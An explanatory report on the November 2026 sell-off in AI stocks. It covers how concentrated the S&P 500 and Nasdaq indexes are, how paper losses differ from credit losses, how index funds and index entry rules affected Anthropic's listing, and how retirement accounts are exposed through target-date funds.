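# AI Stock Concentration and Fears of a Financial Crisis after the November 2026 Sell-off

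## The November 2026 sell-off and the terms needed to discuss it

AI stocks are shares whose value depends heavily on spending on artificial intelligence or on revenue from it. The companies include chipmakers such as Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD); hyperscalers (the largest cloud-computing companies) such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle; specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which buy AI chips and rent out access to them; and publicly traded AI developers such as Anthropic. Writers differ on which companies to include. In November 2026 these shares fell sharply and pulled the main US stock indexes down with them.

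The sell-off renewed warnings that a crash in AI stocks would destroy a large amount of household wealth, much of it in retirement accounts. Some commentators also feared a financial crisis, in which lenders fail or stop lending and even creditworthy borrowers lose access to credit. A crash could destroy household wealth without causing a financial crisis, and the evidence for the two risks is different.

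### Market value and stock indexes

A company's market capitalisation, or market value, is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had a market value of roughly $3 trillion when trading closed on Friday 20 November. Its share price rose 31.5% the following Monday. The number of shares stayed the same, so its market value rose by the same proportion, or about $945 billion. *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a similar gain of $950 billion. The calculation applies the latest price to every share, including those not traded that day, so Nvidia gained this market value without investors paying an equal sum into the company.

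A stock index tracks the combined price of a group of shares. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies. The Nasdaq Composite covers nearly every company listed on the Nasdaq exchange, and the Nasdaq 100 covers about 100 of the largest non-financial ones. In all three, a company counts roughly in proportion to its market value, so Nvidia moves them far more than a small company does. A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. Investors usually call a fall of at least 20% a bear market.

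### Share prices from October to December

The S&P 500 reached its record close of 7,818.93 on 6 October. The Nasdaq Composite also set a record that day, and Nvidia's market value approached $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). Choe (2026), in *US stocks rise to a new record*, reported that the S&P 500 had gained 23% since late March despite war with Iran, high inflation and rising bond yields.

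AI stocks weakened well before the US midterm elections of 3 November. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026) noted that the Nasdaq 100 was already in a correction on 2 November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and the market as a whole rallied on 4 November. The S&P 500 rose 1.6% to 7,688.62, less than 2% below its record. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. Some AI stocks fell even during the rally. Nvidia slipped 3%, and two data-centre suppliers, the power producer Vistra and the equipment maker Vertiv, lost 14% and 13%.

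The selling spread on 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its largest one-day drop since April 2025, and the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%. Nvidia lost 9%, AMD lost 17%, and a semiconductor index lost 12%, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The Composite had fallen by more than 500 points on four other days since mid-October.

The S&P 500 began a second, deeper decline a week later, on 12 November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that day after revelations of extramarital affairs, including one with a businesswoman alleged to have ties to Chinese intelligence. The index fell that day and on each of the next six trading days. *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days* (Choe, 2026) described how Nvidia shares dropped 2.9% on 18 November even though the company had just reported better earnings than analysts expected.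 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time that week. They rose 17% on their first day, 19 November, and fell about 9% on their second.

That second day, Friday 20 November, was the worst of the streak. The S&P 500 lost 3.7% and closed 11.6% below its record, which put it in a correction. The Nasdaq Composite gave up all its gains for the year. Micron, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD each fell by roughly 12% to 14%, and a strategist at the bank BNP Paribas spoke of "panic selling" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*).

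Nvidia's board had refused Huang's offer to come back. President Donald Trump lobbied the directors over the weekend, and on Monday 23 November they reinstated Huang as CEO. *Nvidia's comeback bet* (Condon, 2026) reports that Trump said on television that the falling market had "probably" influenced his thinking. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5%, their largest one-day gain since 2003. *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 gained 4.7% and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 added more than $2 trillion in market value.

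The recovery was uneven. The S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% on the morning of 25 November but closed down only 0.3%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). It gained 1.6% on 27 November to finish its best week since April 2025, according to KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). Even so, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were on course that day for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). Prices rose again on 30 November and 1 December.

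They fell back on 4 December. Nvidia lost 7.8% after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, a day after senators questioned Huang about the suspected diversion of its chips to China. Press reports also said revenue at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's internal target. Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 dropped 1.5% even though more of its stocks rose than fell.

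The table gives closing levels and their distance from the 6 October record. The closes for 20 and 30 November are each the next session's close minus that session's gain in points. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) supplies the figures used to calculate the 30 November close.

| Close | S&P 500 | Below record | Nasdaq Composite | Below record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
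| 6 October | 7,818.93 | – | 27,599.79 | – |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | 11.6% | 22,617.73 | 18.1% |
| 23 November | 7,237.17 | 7.4% | 24,089.56 | 12.7% |
| 25 November | 7,182.78 | 8.1% | 23,585.80 | 14.5% |
| 27 November | 7,297.49 | 6.7% | 24,129.50 | 12.6% |
| 30 November | 7,344.73 | 6.1% | 24,479.21 | 11.3% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | 24,186.78 | 12.4% |

In early December, then, the S&P 500 had recovered a little under half of its fall and the Nasdaq Composite about a third.

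### Why prices fell

Investors mostly attributed the 5 November sell-off to politics. Democrats had won Congress and several governorships, some in states with many data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a national moratorium on building more. According to Gioino, voters had also passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data centre construction. AI suppliers' share prices depended on expectations of very fast construction, and permit delays would postpone or prevent sales of chips and equipment. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US data centre capacity due in 2028.

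The pattern of losses fits this account fairly well. A slowdown reduces suppliers' orders, but it at least lowers spending by the hyperscalers, the big technology companies that pay for the construction. On 4 November suppliers such as Vertiv fell while some of the hyperscalers rose. On 5 November Amazon and Alphabet each fell 2.2%, while the semiconductor index fell 12%.

The Nasdaq 100 entered its correction the day before the vote, so politics cannot explain the whole decline. CoreWeave and Nebius, a similar company, fell 10% and 15% respectively on 5 November, but both had lost at least half their value since 6 October, so most of their fall came on other days. The Straits Times attributed their decline to doubts about financing, which had persisted since US interest rates rose in late summer. Investors were also questioning whether AI would ever earn enough to justify what companies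 were spending on it.

Higher interest rates push share prices down partly by raising the cost of borrowing, which matters most to companies that build with borrowed money. They also let investors earn more from safe government bonds, so investors pay less for profits that are many years away. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, had raised its rate in September, and by 4 December traders saw a roughly 95% chance of another rise the following week. But interest rates look more like an ongoing burden on AI companies than the trigger for the selling on 5 November. The yield on ten-year government bonds was at least 5.28% on the day of the stock market record and 5.02% on 4 December, and on 5 November it fell to its lowest level since 9 September as investors looked for safety.

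Lichtenberg lists further pressures in the week that ended on 20 November: worries about slower data centre expansion and borrowing costs, a threat by Trump to tax US companies that build data centres abroad, and Huang's departure. Most of these explanations are guesses by market watchers, and nobody surveyed the sellers. Huang's return is better evidence than the rest, because the news came at a known moment and prices responded at once. The S&P 500 recovered more than half of the previous week's loss in a day, and CoreWeave shares rose 22.3%.

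Huang's job could matter this much because of how Nvidia did business. Condon describes supply deals that rested on a handshake with him, and arrangements in which Nvidia helped unprofitable customers buy its chips by agreeing to buy computing capacity from them. Investors feared that some of these deals would fall apart without him. His reinstatement did not end the investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the FBI, California's attorney general and committees of Congress (Hong, 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*).

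### What the trillion-dollar figures measure

On 5 November, the combined market value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 fell by $2.5 trillion over the full day, according to The Straits Times. Gioino's article, published before trading ended, put the loss across all US stocks at about $3 trillion. Neither figure is for the Nasdaq Composite, although headlines used only the word "Nasdaq".

Earlier in the session, Almazora reported that the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion, which is consistent with the later figure of $2.5 trillion. If $2.5 trillion was 6.4% of the index's value, the index was worth about $39 trillion before the fall, and the 5.2% drop Almazora saw would be about $2 trillion. Most of the Nasdaq 100's loss is also part of the loss on all US stocks, so adding the two figures would count the same shares twice.

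Schmedders (2026), a professor of finance at IMD Business School, wrote in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that companies supplying the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November. This figure covers companies selected by what they sell, regardless of index, over about five months instead of one day. It is a net change, so it includes their gains and losses on the way to the October record. It also includes part of the 5 November fall, so it cannot be added to the $2.5 trillion.

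### Paper losses and credit losses

All of these figures measure paper losses, which are falls in the market price of something still held. A saver with $10,000 of Nvidia shares at the close on 4 November had about $9,100 a day later, a paper loss of $900. Selling then would have made the loss final, but Nvidia would not have broken a promise to the saver, because it never agreed to repay shareholders what they paid for their shares.

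A credit loss is money that a lender does not get back. Suppose someone had instead lent Nvidia $10,000 by buying its bonds. Nvidia would have owed that person $10,000 plus interest on both 4 and 5 November, whatever happened to its shares. The lender would suffer a credit loss only if Nvidia stopped paying. If the lender then recovered $7,000 of the original $10,000, the credit loss would be $3,000.

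The $2.5 trillion therefore does not measure how much debt, if any, went unpaid. Much of the later fall reversed in a single session on 23 November, when the Nasdaq 100 regained more than $2 trillion without any borrower repaying debt.

Paper losses can lead to credit losses when someone has borrowed against the shares. For example, an investor might put up $4,000 and borrow $6,000 to buy $10,000 of Nvidia shares. Nvidia fell by about a third between 9 and 20 November, which would have reduced the value of those shares to about $6,700. That was enough to repay the lender, but it would have left the investor with only about $700 of the original $4,000. Over the longer period from 6 October to 20 November, Nvidia fell by about half, from nearly $6 trillion to roughly $3 trillion. Shares bought for $10,000 on 6 October would have been worth about $5,000 on 20 November, $1,000 less than the debt.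 Lenders usually demand more money or sell the shares before that point. If this lender had done neither, and the investor had nothing else to pay with, the $1,000 would have been a credit loss. The investor's paper loss would have been $5,000 with or without borrowing, but without borrowing there would have been no credit loss.

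## How large AI companies have become in stock indexes

Falls in a few AI stocks can pull the S&P 500 into a correction because the index weights companies by market value. By November 2026, ten companies made up about 39% of the index.

### How an index weights its companies

Suppose an index has three members worth $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, for a total of $100 billion. Their weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the largest company's shares rise by half and the others do not move, the total becomes $130 billion and the index rises 30%, which is the company's weight multiplied by its gain (60% × 50%). The company now makes up $90 billion of the $130 billion, or 69%, so the same percentage change in its share price will now move the index more.

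A fund that tracks this index does not have to trade when the weights change. If it owns 1% of each company's shares, its largest holding grows from $600 million to $900 million and the fund still matches the index. It trades when savers put money in or take it out, and when the index adds or drops a company.

The S&P 500 weights each company by its float, the shares that outside investors can trade, which leaves out large blocks that founders or other insiders keep. In an April consultation document, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026), which runs the index, estimated that a company newly added at the end of March would have made up 0.179% of the index with a float of $100 billion, 1.757% with $1 trillion and 3.454% with $2 trillion. The weight does not quite double between $1 trillion and $2 trillion because adding the company also increases the index's total value. The figures imply that the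 existing members' float was worth about $55.9 trillion, since 1 ÷ (55.9 + 1) is 1.757%.

That total allows a rough estimate of Nvidia's share of the index. The S&P 500 gained about 23% between late March and its record on 6 October, which would put its value near $69 trillion. Nvidia was then worth almost $6 trillion, or 8% to 9% of the index. By 20 November the index was worth about $61 trillion and Nvidia about $3 trillion, or 5%. The $945 billion that Nvidia gained on Huang's return was 1.5% of the index's value, so Nvidia directly accounted for about a third of the index's 4.7% gain on 23 November.

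### Measures of concentration

Concentration is the share of an index's total value that its largest companies make up. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in late November that the ten largest companies made up 39% of the S&P 500, a figure from the broker Charles Schwab, and that the five largest made up 29%. A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would have had $29,000 in those five stocks.

The effective number of stocks takes every weight into account. To calculate it, write each weight as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and divide 1 by the sum:

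effective number = 1 ÷ (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The effective number is 500 for an index of 500 equally weighted stocks, each with a weight of 0.002, and 1 for an index with a single stock. For the S&P 500 in November, suppose the five largest stocks shared 29% of the index's weight equally, the next five shared 10% and the other 490 shared 61%.

| Group | Weight of each stock | Sum of squared weights |
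|---|---|---|
| Five largest | 5.8% | 0.01682 |
| Next five | 2.0% | 0.00200 |
| Other 490 | 0.124% | 0.00076 |
| All 500 | – | 0.01958 |

Dividing 1 by 0.01958 gives about 51, so by this measure the S&P 500 was as concentrated as an index of 51 equally weighted stocks. The true number was lower, because the weights within each group are unequal, which increases the sum of squares. The five largest stocks account for 86% of that sum.

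The top-ten share and the effective number can indicate opposite changes in concentration. Schwab Asset Management's *Every Brea(d)th You Take* put the top ten at 40% and the top five at about 27% in August 2025, which gives an effective number of about 53 on the same assumptions. By November 2026 the top-ten share had fallen by one percentage point, which suggests lower concentration, but the effective number had also fallen slightly, which suggests higher concentration. This happened because the five largest companies had gained weight while the next five had lost it.

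The top-ten share is more convenient for estimating the effect of a crash. If the ten largest stocks, which make up 39% of the S&P 500, fell 40% and the other 490 did not move, the index would fall by 39% × 40%, or 15.6%. *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the top ten made up just 17% of the index in 2015, when the same crash would have lowered the index by 6.8%. A crash today would also reduce the top ten's share from 39% to about 28%.

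### Concentration, overvaluation and correlation

A high top-ten share does not show that stocks are overvalued. Stocks are overvalued when their prices are higher than future profits will justify, and index weights contain no information about profits. The share also does not show the extent to which the companies' stocks will fall together. That depends on correlation, which measures how closely prices move with each other. It is 1 for stocks that always move in step, 0 for stocks whose movements are unrelated, and negative for stocks that tend to move in opposite directions.

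If ten companies again made up 39% of an index, but each sold for only eight times its annual profit and they all worked in different industries, a 40% fall in all ten would still lower the index by 15.6%. But such a fall would be unlikely, because investors already expect little growth at those prices and a bad year for an oil company would not necessarily hurt a supermarket chain. Savers in this index would be exposed to bad luck at one or two big companies, a much smaller worry than a general crash.

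An index could hold 100 companies at 1% each, all of them chip designers, memory makers, cloud companies, power producers or suppliers of cooling equipment. Its effective number would be 100, almost twice that of the S&P 500. But if the hyperscalers halved their spending on AI and every member fell 40%, the index would also fall 40%, despite its equal weights.

A standard formula makes the comparison more exact. Volatility is the typical size of a stock's price swings. If every stock has the same volatility σ, every pair has the same correlation ρ, and H is the sum of squared weights, then

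index volatility = σ × √(H + ρ(1 − H))

If each stock has a volatility of 30% a year and the correlation between stocks is 0.3, an index of 500 equally weighted stocks has a volatility of 16.5%. An index with an effective number of 51 stocks has a volatility of 16.8%. With 100 equally weighted stocks and a correlation of 0.7, volatility is 25.2%. In this calculation, losing nine-tenths of the effective stocks barely changes volatility, but the higher correlation raises it substantially. The calculation understates the danger of concentration, because the largest companies in the S&P 500 have a business in common and their stocks probably move together more than the average pair.

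During the sell-off, chipmakers plunged together on 20 November because of the correlation among AI stocks. Concentration explains why the S&P 500 fell on 4 December even though most of its stocks rose, since those that fell had much larger weights.

Charles Schwab's *Equity Diversification in an Era of Concentration*, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in August, similarly warns that a few technology companies account for much of the market's value and profit growth, both of which depend on the same AI spending.

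### Which companies count as AI stocks

The ten largest companies and the AI companies only partly overlap, and the AI share of the index depends heavily on which companies are counted. The narrowest definition counts only Nvidia, which made up 5% to 9% of the S&P 500 between October and late November. The most common shorthand is the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), which made up a third of the index in October, according to Marketplace's *Your retirement account is probably invested in AI* (2026).

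The Magnificent Seven are at best a rough match for the AI companies in stock indexes. Apple built its business on phones and Tesla on cars, and the group leaves out Broadcom, Micron, AMD and Oracle, all of which fell with Nvidia in November or December. A wider definition would also include data-centre suppliers such as Vistra and Vertiv. Each addition raises AI's share of an index and makes the group more mixed.

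Estimates of AI's share of the index depend most on how they count the hyperscalers. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earned large profits from advertising, shopping and software before the AI boom. If investors gave up on AI, these companies would keep those businesses and could stop spending on data centres, whereas Nvidia would lose its main source of revenue. One could therefore count only the part of each company's value that depends on AI. If half of the Magnificent Seven's value depended on AI, the AI share of the index would be about 17% instead of a third. Nobody can observe the true fraction, so these estimates rely heavily on judgement.

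The main index families split the large AI companies across official industry categories. Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple are in information technology, Alphabet and Meta are in communication services, and Amazon is in consumer goods. The S&P 500 also leaves out the best-known AI developers. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Anthropic has not yet qualified even though its market value reached $1.58 trillion on 3 December, just below Meta's $1.63 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

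### Earlier peaks and other countries

In 1990 the ten largest companies made up roughly 19% of the S&P 500. *The 'Great Narrowing'* (Frawley, 2026) points out that they included IBM, Exxon, General Electric and Philip Morris, so no single industry dominated. The top ten's share was slightly lower in 2015 and then more than doubled within about ten years. *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) put it at a record 43% in July 2026.

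| Date | Ten largest | Five largest | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about 19% | – | Frawley |
| 2015 | 17% | – | Carlson |
| August 2025 | 40% | about 27% | Schwab Asset Management |
| July 2026 | 43% | – | Greenberg |
| September 2026 | almost 40% | – | Carlson |
| November 2026 | about 39% | 29% | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

Price changes may have caused part of the drop after July. The sources may also use different methods, such as counting Alphabet's two classes of shares as one company or two. A gap of three or four points between sources is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

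The current concentration is usually compared with the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. Charles Schwab's *3 Ways to Navigate Mega-Cap Concentration Risks* (2025) found that the 40% share in September 2025 was the highest in more than 35 years. The S&P 500 was therefore more concentrated than at any point during the dot-com bubble, which burst in March 2000, but this does not show whether its companies were more overvalued.

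A 35-year record goes back only to about 1990, when concentration was low. The US market was also concentrated in the 1950s and 1960s, when AT&T, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and IBM were among its largest companies. Their combined share declined over decades rather than in one crash. They sold different things (telephone service, cars, oil and computers), so a fall in demand for one product would not have hit them all. Today's largest companies depend on the same kind of spending, which is more unusual than their size.

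Carlson cites a chart by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan showing that most other national markets are even more concentrated than the American one. Smaller countries have fewer large companies, so one or two can dominate an index. Some of these dominant companies are AI suppliers. The chipmaker TSMC has a very large weight in Taiwan's main index, and the memory chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix have large weights in South Korea's. An American saver who moved money into those two markets would still depend on AI spending.

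World indexes reduce this concentration but don't eliminate it. If US stocks make up 60% of a world index, companies that make up 39% of the US portion make up about 23% of the world index, and a 40% fall in their shares would lower it by about 9%. Technology's weight in the MSCI All Country World Index doubled from 15% at the start of 2016 to 30% in mid-2026, according to Charles Schwab.

### Whether concentration predicts lower returns

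Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan of the bank Morgan Stanley compared the S&P 500's returns in periods of rising and falling concentration. Carlson reports that returns were above average while concentration rose and below average while it fell. He concludes that concentration is a feature of rising markets.

This finding describes concentration and returns over the same period, and it is partly arithmetic, because when the largest stocks do best, they raise both the index and their own share of it. Predicting returns would require knowing whether high concentration leads to poor returns later. Concentration takes a decade or more to build up, so even a century of data contains only a handful of separate peaks to learn from. The index did badly for years after the 2000 peak, while the decline from the 1960s was slow.

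Concentration has also been a poor signal of when to sell. Carlson first wrote about worries over it in 2018, and the market then became more concentrated and rose strongly. Someone who sold in 2018 would have missed most of the gains that were at risk in the November 2026 sell-off.

If the top ten companies went from 39% of the S&P 500 back to a normal 17% while other stocks stood still, their shares would fall by about 68% and the index by about 27%. The same change could happen without any loss if other companies grew faster for long enough. Concentration helps to measure the possible damage, but is little help in predicting whether or when it will happen.

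Defenders of current prices point out that the largest companies also earn a large share of profits. Charles Schwab found that technology companies' earnings per share, relative to those of other companies, had grown even faster than their weight in the world index. If so, investors were mostly paying for real profits, unlike many buyers of dot-com stocks in 1999. This is a good argument against the claim that high concentration alone proves a bubble.

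Profits are a weaker reply to the worry about AI, because the spending boom itself produces some of them. Technology was expected to deliver 47.6% of the growth in global company earnings in 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives, and that growth depends heavily on purchases by the largest technology companies. Accounting rules strengthen the effect. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $100 billion for chips that cost the chipmaker $30 billion to produce. The chipmaker reports a $70 billion profit at once, while the hyperscaler spreads its cost over the chips' useful life. If that is five years, the hyperscaler deducts only $20 billion in the first year. Their combined profit that year rises by $50 billion before anyone has earned any money from using the chips.

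The hyperscaler must deduct another $20 billion in each of the next four years. Combined profits then fall unless the hyperscaler earns enough from AI or the industry buys even more chips. If construction slows, a share price that looks reasonable against this year's profits could turn out to be far too high.

### Whether index funds amplify rises and falls

Some critics blame index funds, also called passive funds, for the size of the largest companies. *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms* (Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng, 2025) reports that these funds held 0.44% of the US stock market in 1993 and 16% in 2021, when they managed $8.4 trillion of US shares. The paper also cites an estimate of 33% that includes other investors who stay close to an index. Many holdings of target-date funds, the standard choice in many workplace retirement plans, are index funds.

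When a saver puts $100 into an S&P 500 fund, the fund buys $39 of the ten largest companies and $61 of the rest, in proportion to their current market value. Russell Investments' *Is passive feeding the FAANGed mega-cap beast?* argues that index funds should therefore not affect any one stock more than another, provided that larger stocks are proportionally easier to trade.

Jiang and colleagues challenge this reasoning. Suppose enthusiastic investors have already bid up the shares of a very large company. Some hedge funds think the shares are overpriced and have sold them short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Savers then move money from active funds, whose managers choose stocks, to index funds. The index funds buy the company's shares, and the hedge funds must sell more of them short to meet the demand.

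A hedge fund's bet against a small company is a tiny part of its portfolio, and the gains and losses tend to cancel out against other bets. This doesn't work for a bet against one of the largest companies because the bet is too big, so hedge funds will increase it only if the price rises. But at a higher price, each 1% rise costs them more dollars, which makes the bet riskier again, so the price must rise further. Mutual funds that cannot sell short have a milder version of this problem when they hold less of a giant company than the index does.

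To estimate the effect, Jiang and colleagues built a model market of 1,686 companies in five size groups, with six in the top group, and increased the number of passive investors sixfold. When the extra investors brought new money into the market, shares in the six largest companies rose 11.8% and shares in the smallest companies rose 7.0%. When the model also accounted for the fact that smaller companies' shares tend to react more to the market as a whole, the largest companies rose 7.5% and the smallest 7.7%. The largest companies still gained more than medium-sized ones.

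Savers who only switched from active to passive funds had no effect if the index included every stock and the market had no enthusiasts. If the index covered only the 186 largest companies, the top six rose by 5% to 6% and the smallest fell by about half a percent. Enthusiasts strengthen the effect for the large companies they favour, which in 2026 would probably include AI companies.

These effects are small compared with the actual rise in concentration. For the top ten to go from 17% to 39% of the S&P 500, their value relative to the other 490 had to triple. An earlier draft by Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng (2023) estimated that passive investing had made the stocks of the 50 largest US companies rise an extra 30%. Removing a full 30% gain from the top ten would still leave them with about 33% of the index.

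But the model may understate the effect. In one version, investors had to buy almost 4% of the whole market to raise its price by 1%. Other research that Jiang and colleagues cite suggests that buying 0.2% would be enough. One possible reason they give for the difference is that many active funds are less free to trade than the model assumes.

They also tested the theory on fund flows from 1996 to 2020. The largest S&P 500 stocks beat the index in quarters when S&P 500 funds received a lot of money. Afterwards, the company-specific part of these stocks' price swings increased more than it did for smaller stocks. In the S&P 600, an index of small companies, the largest members did not beat the index when money came in. That fits the theory, which applies only to companies that are large relative to the whole economy. It is less clear that the flows caused the gains, because savers may put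 more money into S&P 500 funds when the index's famous companies are doing well, which would produce the same pattern.

Other evidence is mixed. Unterberg, a researcher whose work is described in Advisor Perspectives (2026), estimates that each percentage point of demand from fund flows moves a fund's returns by two to three points, and that half of this pressure remains in prices three years later. In contrast, a Goldman Sachs study mentioned in Fortune (2025) found that companies' business results still have a very strong effect on share prices. Of Dollars and Data's *Is There a Problem with Passive Investing?* accepts that index funds may raise prices slightly, but finds no significant evidence that they distort the prices of the largest companies. On balance, most of the rise in the largest companies' share prices probably came from profits and enthusiasm for AI, and a little came from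 index funds.

The same mechanisms could work in reverse. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports evidence that stocks held by passive investors fall the most when money stops flowing in. But an index fund sells when savers withdraw money, not in response to falling prices, so its effect in a crash depends on whether savers panic. Of every $100 they withdraw, $39 comes from the fund's ten largest holdings. Russell Investments cites evidence that holders of index mutual funds are less likely than other investors to sell. It also cites the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, which found that these funds had been stabilising in times of stress. Flows were more volatile in exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell throughout the day.

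### How indexes admit newly listed AI companies

Index funds must buy a company's stock at its market price on the day the company joins the index. This became a pressing issue when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 and Anthropic listed in November, because both companies were very large from their first day of trading. The main index operators handled these listings differently.

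S&P Dow Jones Indices kept the S&P 500's entry rules unchanged. A newly listed company must trade for at least 12 months, have a float of at least 10% of its shares, and have made a profit both in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. In April, S&P Dow Jones Indices had proposed shortening the wait to six months and exempting companies from the profit and float requirements if they were at least as valuable as the 100th-largest US company, which was worth $112 billion at the end of 2025.

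Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), a campaign group, objected to the changes and said that if they went ahead, regulators should reconsider whether index providers should keep their exemption from the rules for investment advisers. In June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected all three proposals for the S&P 500 and said that size alone should not earn a company an exception. Anthropic therefore cannot join the index before November 2027, and then only if it is profitable. S&P did relax the float requirement for its broader indexes, which aim to cover the entire US market.

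Nasdaq, by contrast, loosened its entry rules for the Nasdaq 100. Since May, a new company can normally join after 15 trading days if its market value would place it among the index's 40 largest members, according to Nasdaq's methodology (2026). Nasdaq also abolished its own 10% minimum float. According to its summary of consultation responses (2026), most of the professional investors who responded supported faster entry, but several individual investors objected that markets would have too little time to settle on a fair price and that savers' money would flow into unproven or overvalued companies.

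Anthropic will join on 21 December, when the index has its annual reshuffle. Its share price shows why the individual investors were worried. The shares closed below the offer price of $83 as late as 25 November and at $121.04 on 3 December, a gain of nearly 50% from their low in six trading days. Some traders may have bought because they expected index funds to buy later, since Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) had given the likely entry date before the shares began trading, but there are other possible reasons for the rise.

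The Nasdaq 100 counts a company with a small float at no more than three times the value of that float. Nasdaq had first proposed a limit of five times. Anthropic offered 980 million shares to the public, according to Associated Press, and MarketWatch's figures imply a total of about 13 billion shares. Its float is therefore about 7.5%, too low for the S&P 500 or for Nasdaq's old rule. At $121.04 a share, the float was worth about $119 billion, so the Nasdaq 100 would count Anthropic at $356 billion instead of $1.58 trillion.

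This gives Anthropic a weight of about 1% in an index worth between $35 trillion and $39 trillion. Funds and other products with over $800 billion track the Nasdaq 100, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), so they would need to buy $7 billion to $8 billion of Anthropic's shares. The same article reports an estimate of roughly $6 billion. *AI: Feeding the Geese Again* (Parekh, 2026), which compares savers in these funds to force-fed geese, reports JPMorgan's estimate of more than $12 billion.

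Business Standard gives a higher figure, more than $19 billion within a month of the listing, because it also counts funds that follow other indexes, such as the Russell 1000 and those of MSCI and Morningstar. That would be about 23% of the $81 billion of shares in the offering.

Index funds are likely to buy more Anthropic shares. Insiders commonly have to wait 180 days after a listing before they can sell, and their sales increase the float. Once the float reached a third of Anthropic's shares, the Nasdaq 100 would weight the company by its full market value. At the 3 December price, that weight would be about 4%, and funds tracking the index would need to hold around $33 billion of its shares.

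## How a fall in AI shares reaches retirement savings

Most Americans who have a retirement plan through a private employer save in a 401(k), an account in which the saver owns the investments and bears any loss. *Your Retirement Savings Are Fueling the AI Bubble* (Palladino, 2026) puts the total in private-sector workers' retirement accounts at $15 trillion. If 70% of that money were in shares, a 10% fall in all share prices would cost savers about $1 trillion on paper.

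### From a pay cheque to the largest companies

Suppose a 30-year-old earns $60,000 a year. Each month she pays $350 into her 401(k) and her employer adds $150. The $500 goes to the company that runs the accounts, such as Fidelity. If she does not pick investments, the plan usually puts the money in a target-date fund, which moves from shares towards bonds as she nears retirement.

A target-date fund typically divides the money among several other funds, which hold US shares, foreign shares and bonds. Suppose it puts 80% into shares, and 70% of that into an S&P 500 fund. Then $400 of her monthly $500 goes into shares, including $280 into the S&P 500 fund. The ten largest companies make up 39% of the index, so $109 of her $500, or 22%, goes into companies she never chose.

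If the fund buys existing shares, the $109 goes to the investors who sold them, not to the companies. Retirement savings pay for data centres only when a fund buys newly issued shares or bonds, or invests through a private fund that finances construction. Palladino is mainly worried about private funds, which the Trump administration has recently made available to 401(k) savers. Her $15 trillion is the amount that savers could in principle put into such funds, not the amount they have put in.

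Roughly two-thirds of Fidelity's 401(k) savers keep their whole balance in a target-date fund, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. This is good evidence that the default fund matters, because Fidelity runs a very large number of accounts. But these savers are probably younger and have smaller balances, so they likely hold less than two-thirds of the money.

### How the mix changes with age

Fund companies move savers from shares to bonds on different schedules. Large US target-date funds commonly hold around 90% in shares for savers in their twenties and thirties, and about half at retirement. In Marketplace's *As Nvidia stock fluctuates and talk of an AI bubble heats up* (2026), financial planner Carolyn McClanahan suggested holding 80% in shares for younger people and 60% for those nearing retirement. Some of her clients hold only 30% to 40% because they neither need nor want the risk.

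A target-date fund also trades to keep its mix of shares and bonds close to its target. Suppose it holds $60 in shares and $40 in bonds, and shares fall 30%. The shares are now worth $42, or 51% of the remaining $82. To return to 60%, the fund sells $7.20 of bonds and buys shares with the money. Its savers therefore buy shares after a fall and sell some after a rise, without having to make a decision.

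This trading limits how far a boom can raise the proportion of an account held in shares. It does not reduce concentration among those shares, because the S&P 500 fund still holds each company at its market weight. A 58-year-old in a target-date fund has a smaller proportion of their account in shares than a 30-year-old, but holds the same mix of companies.

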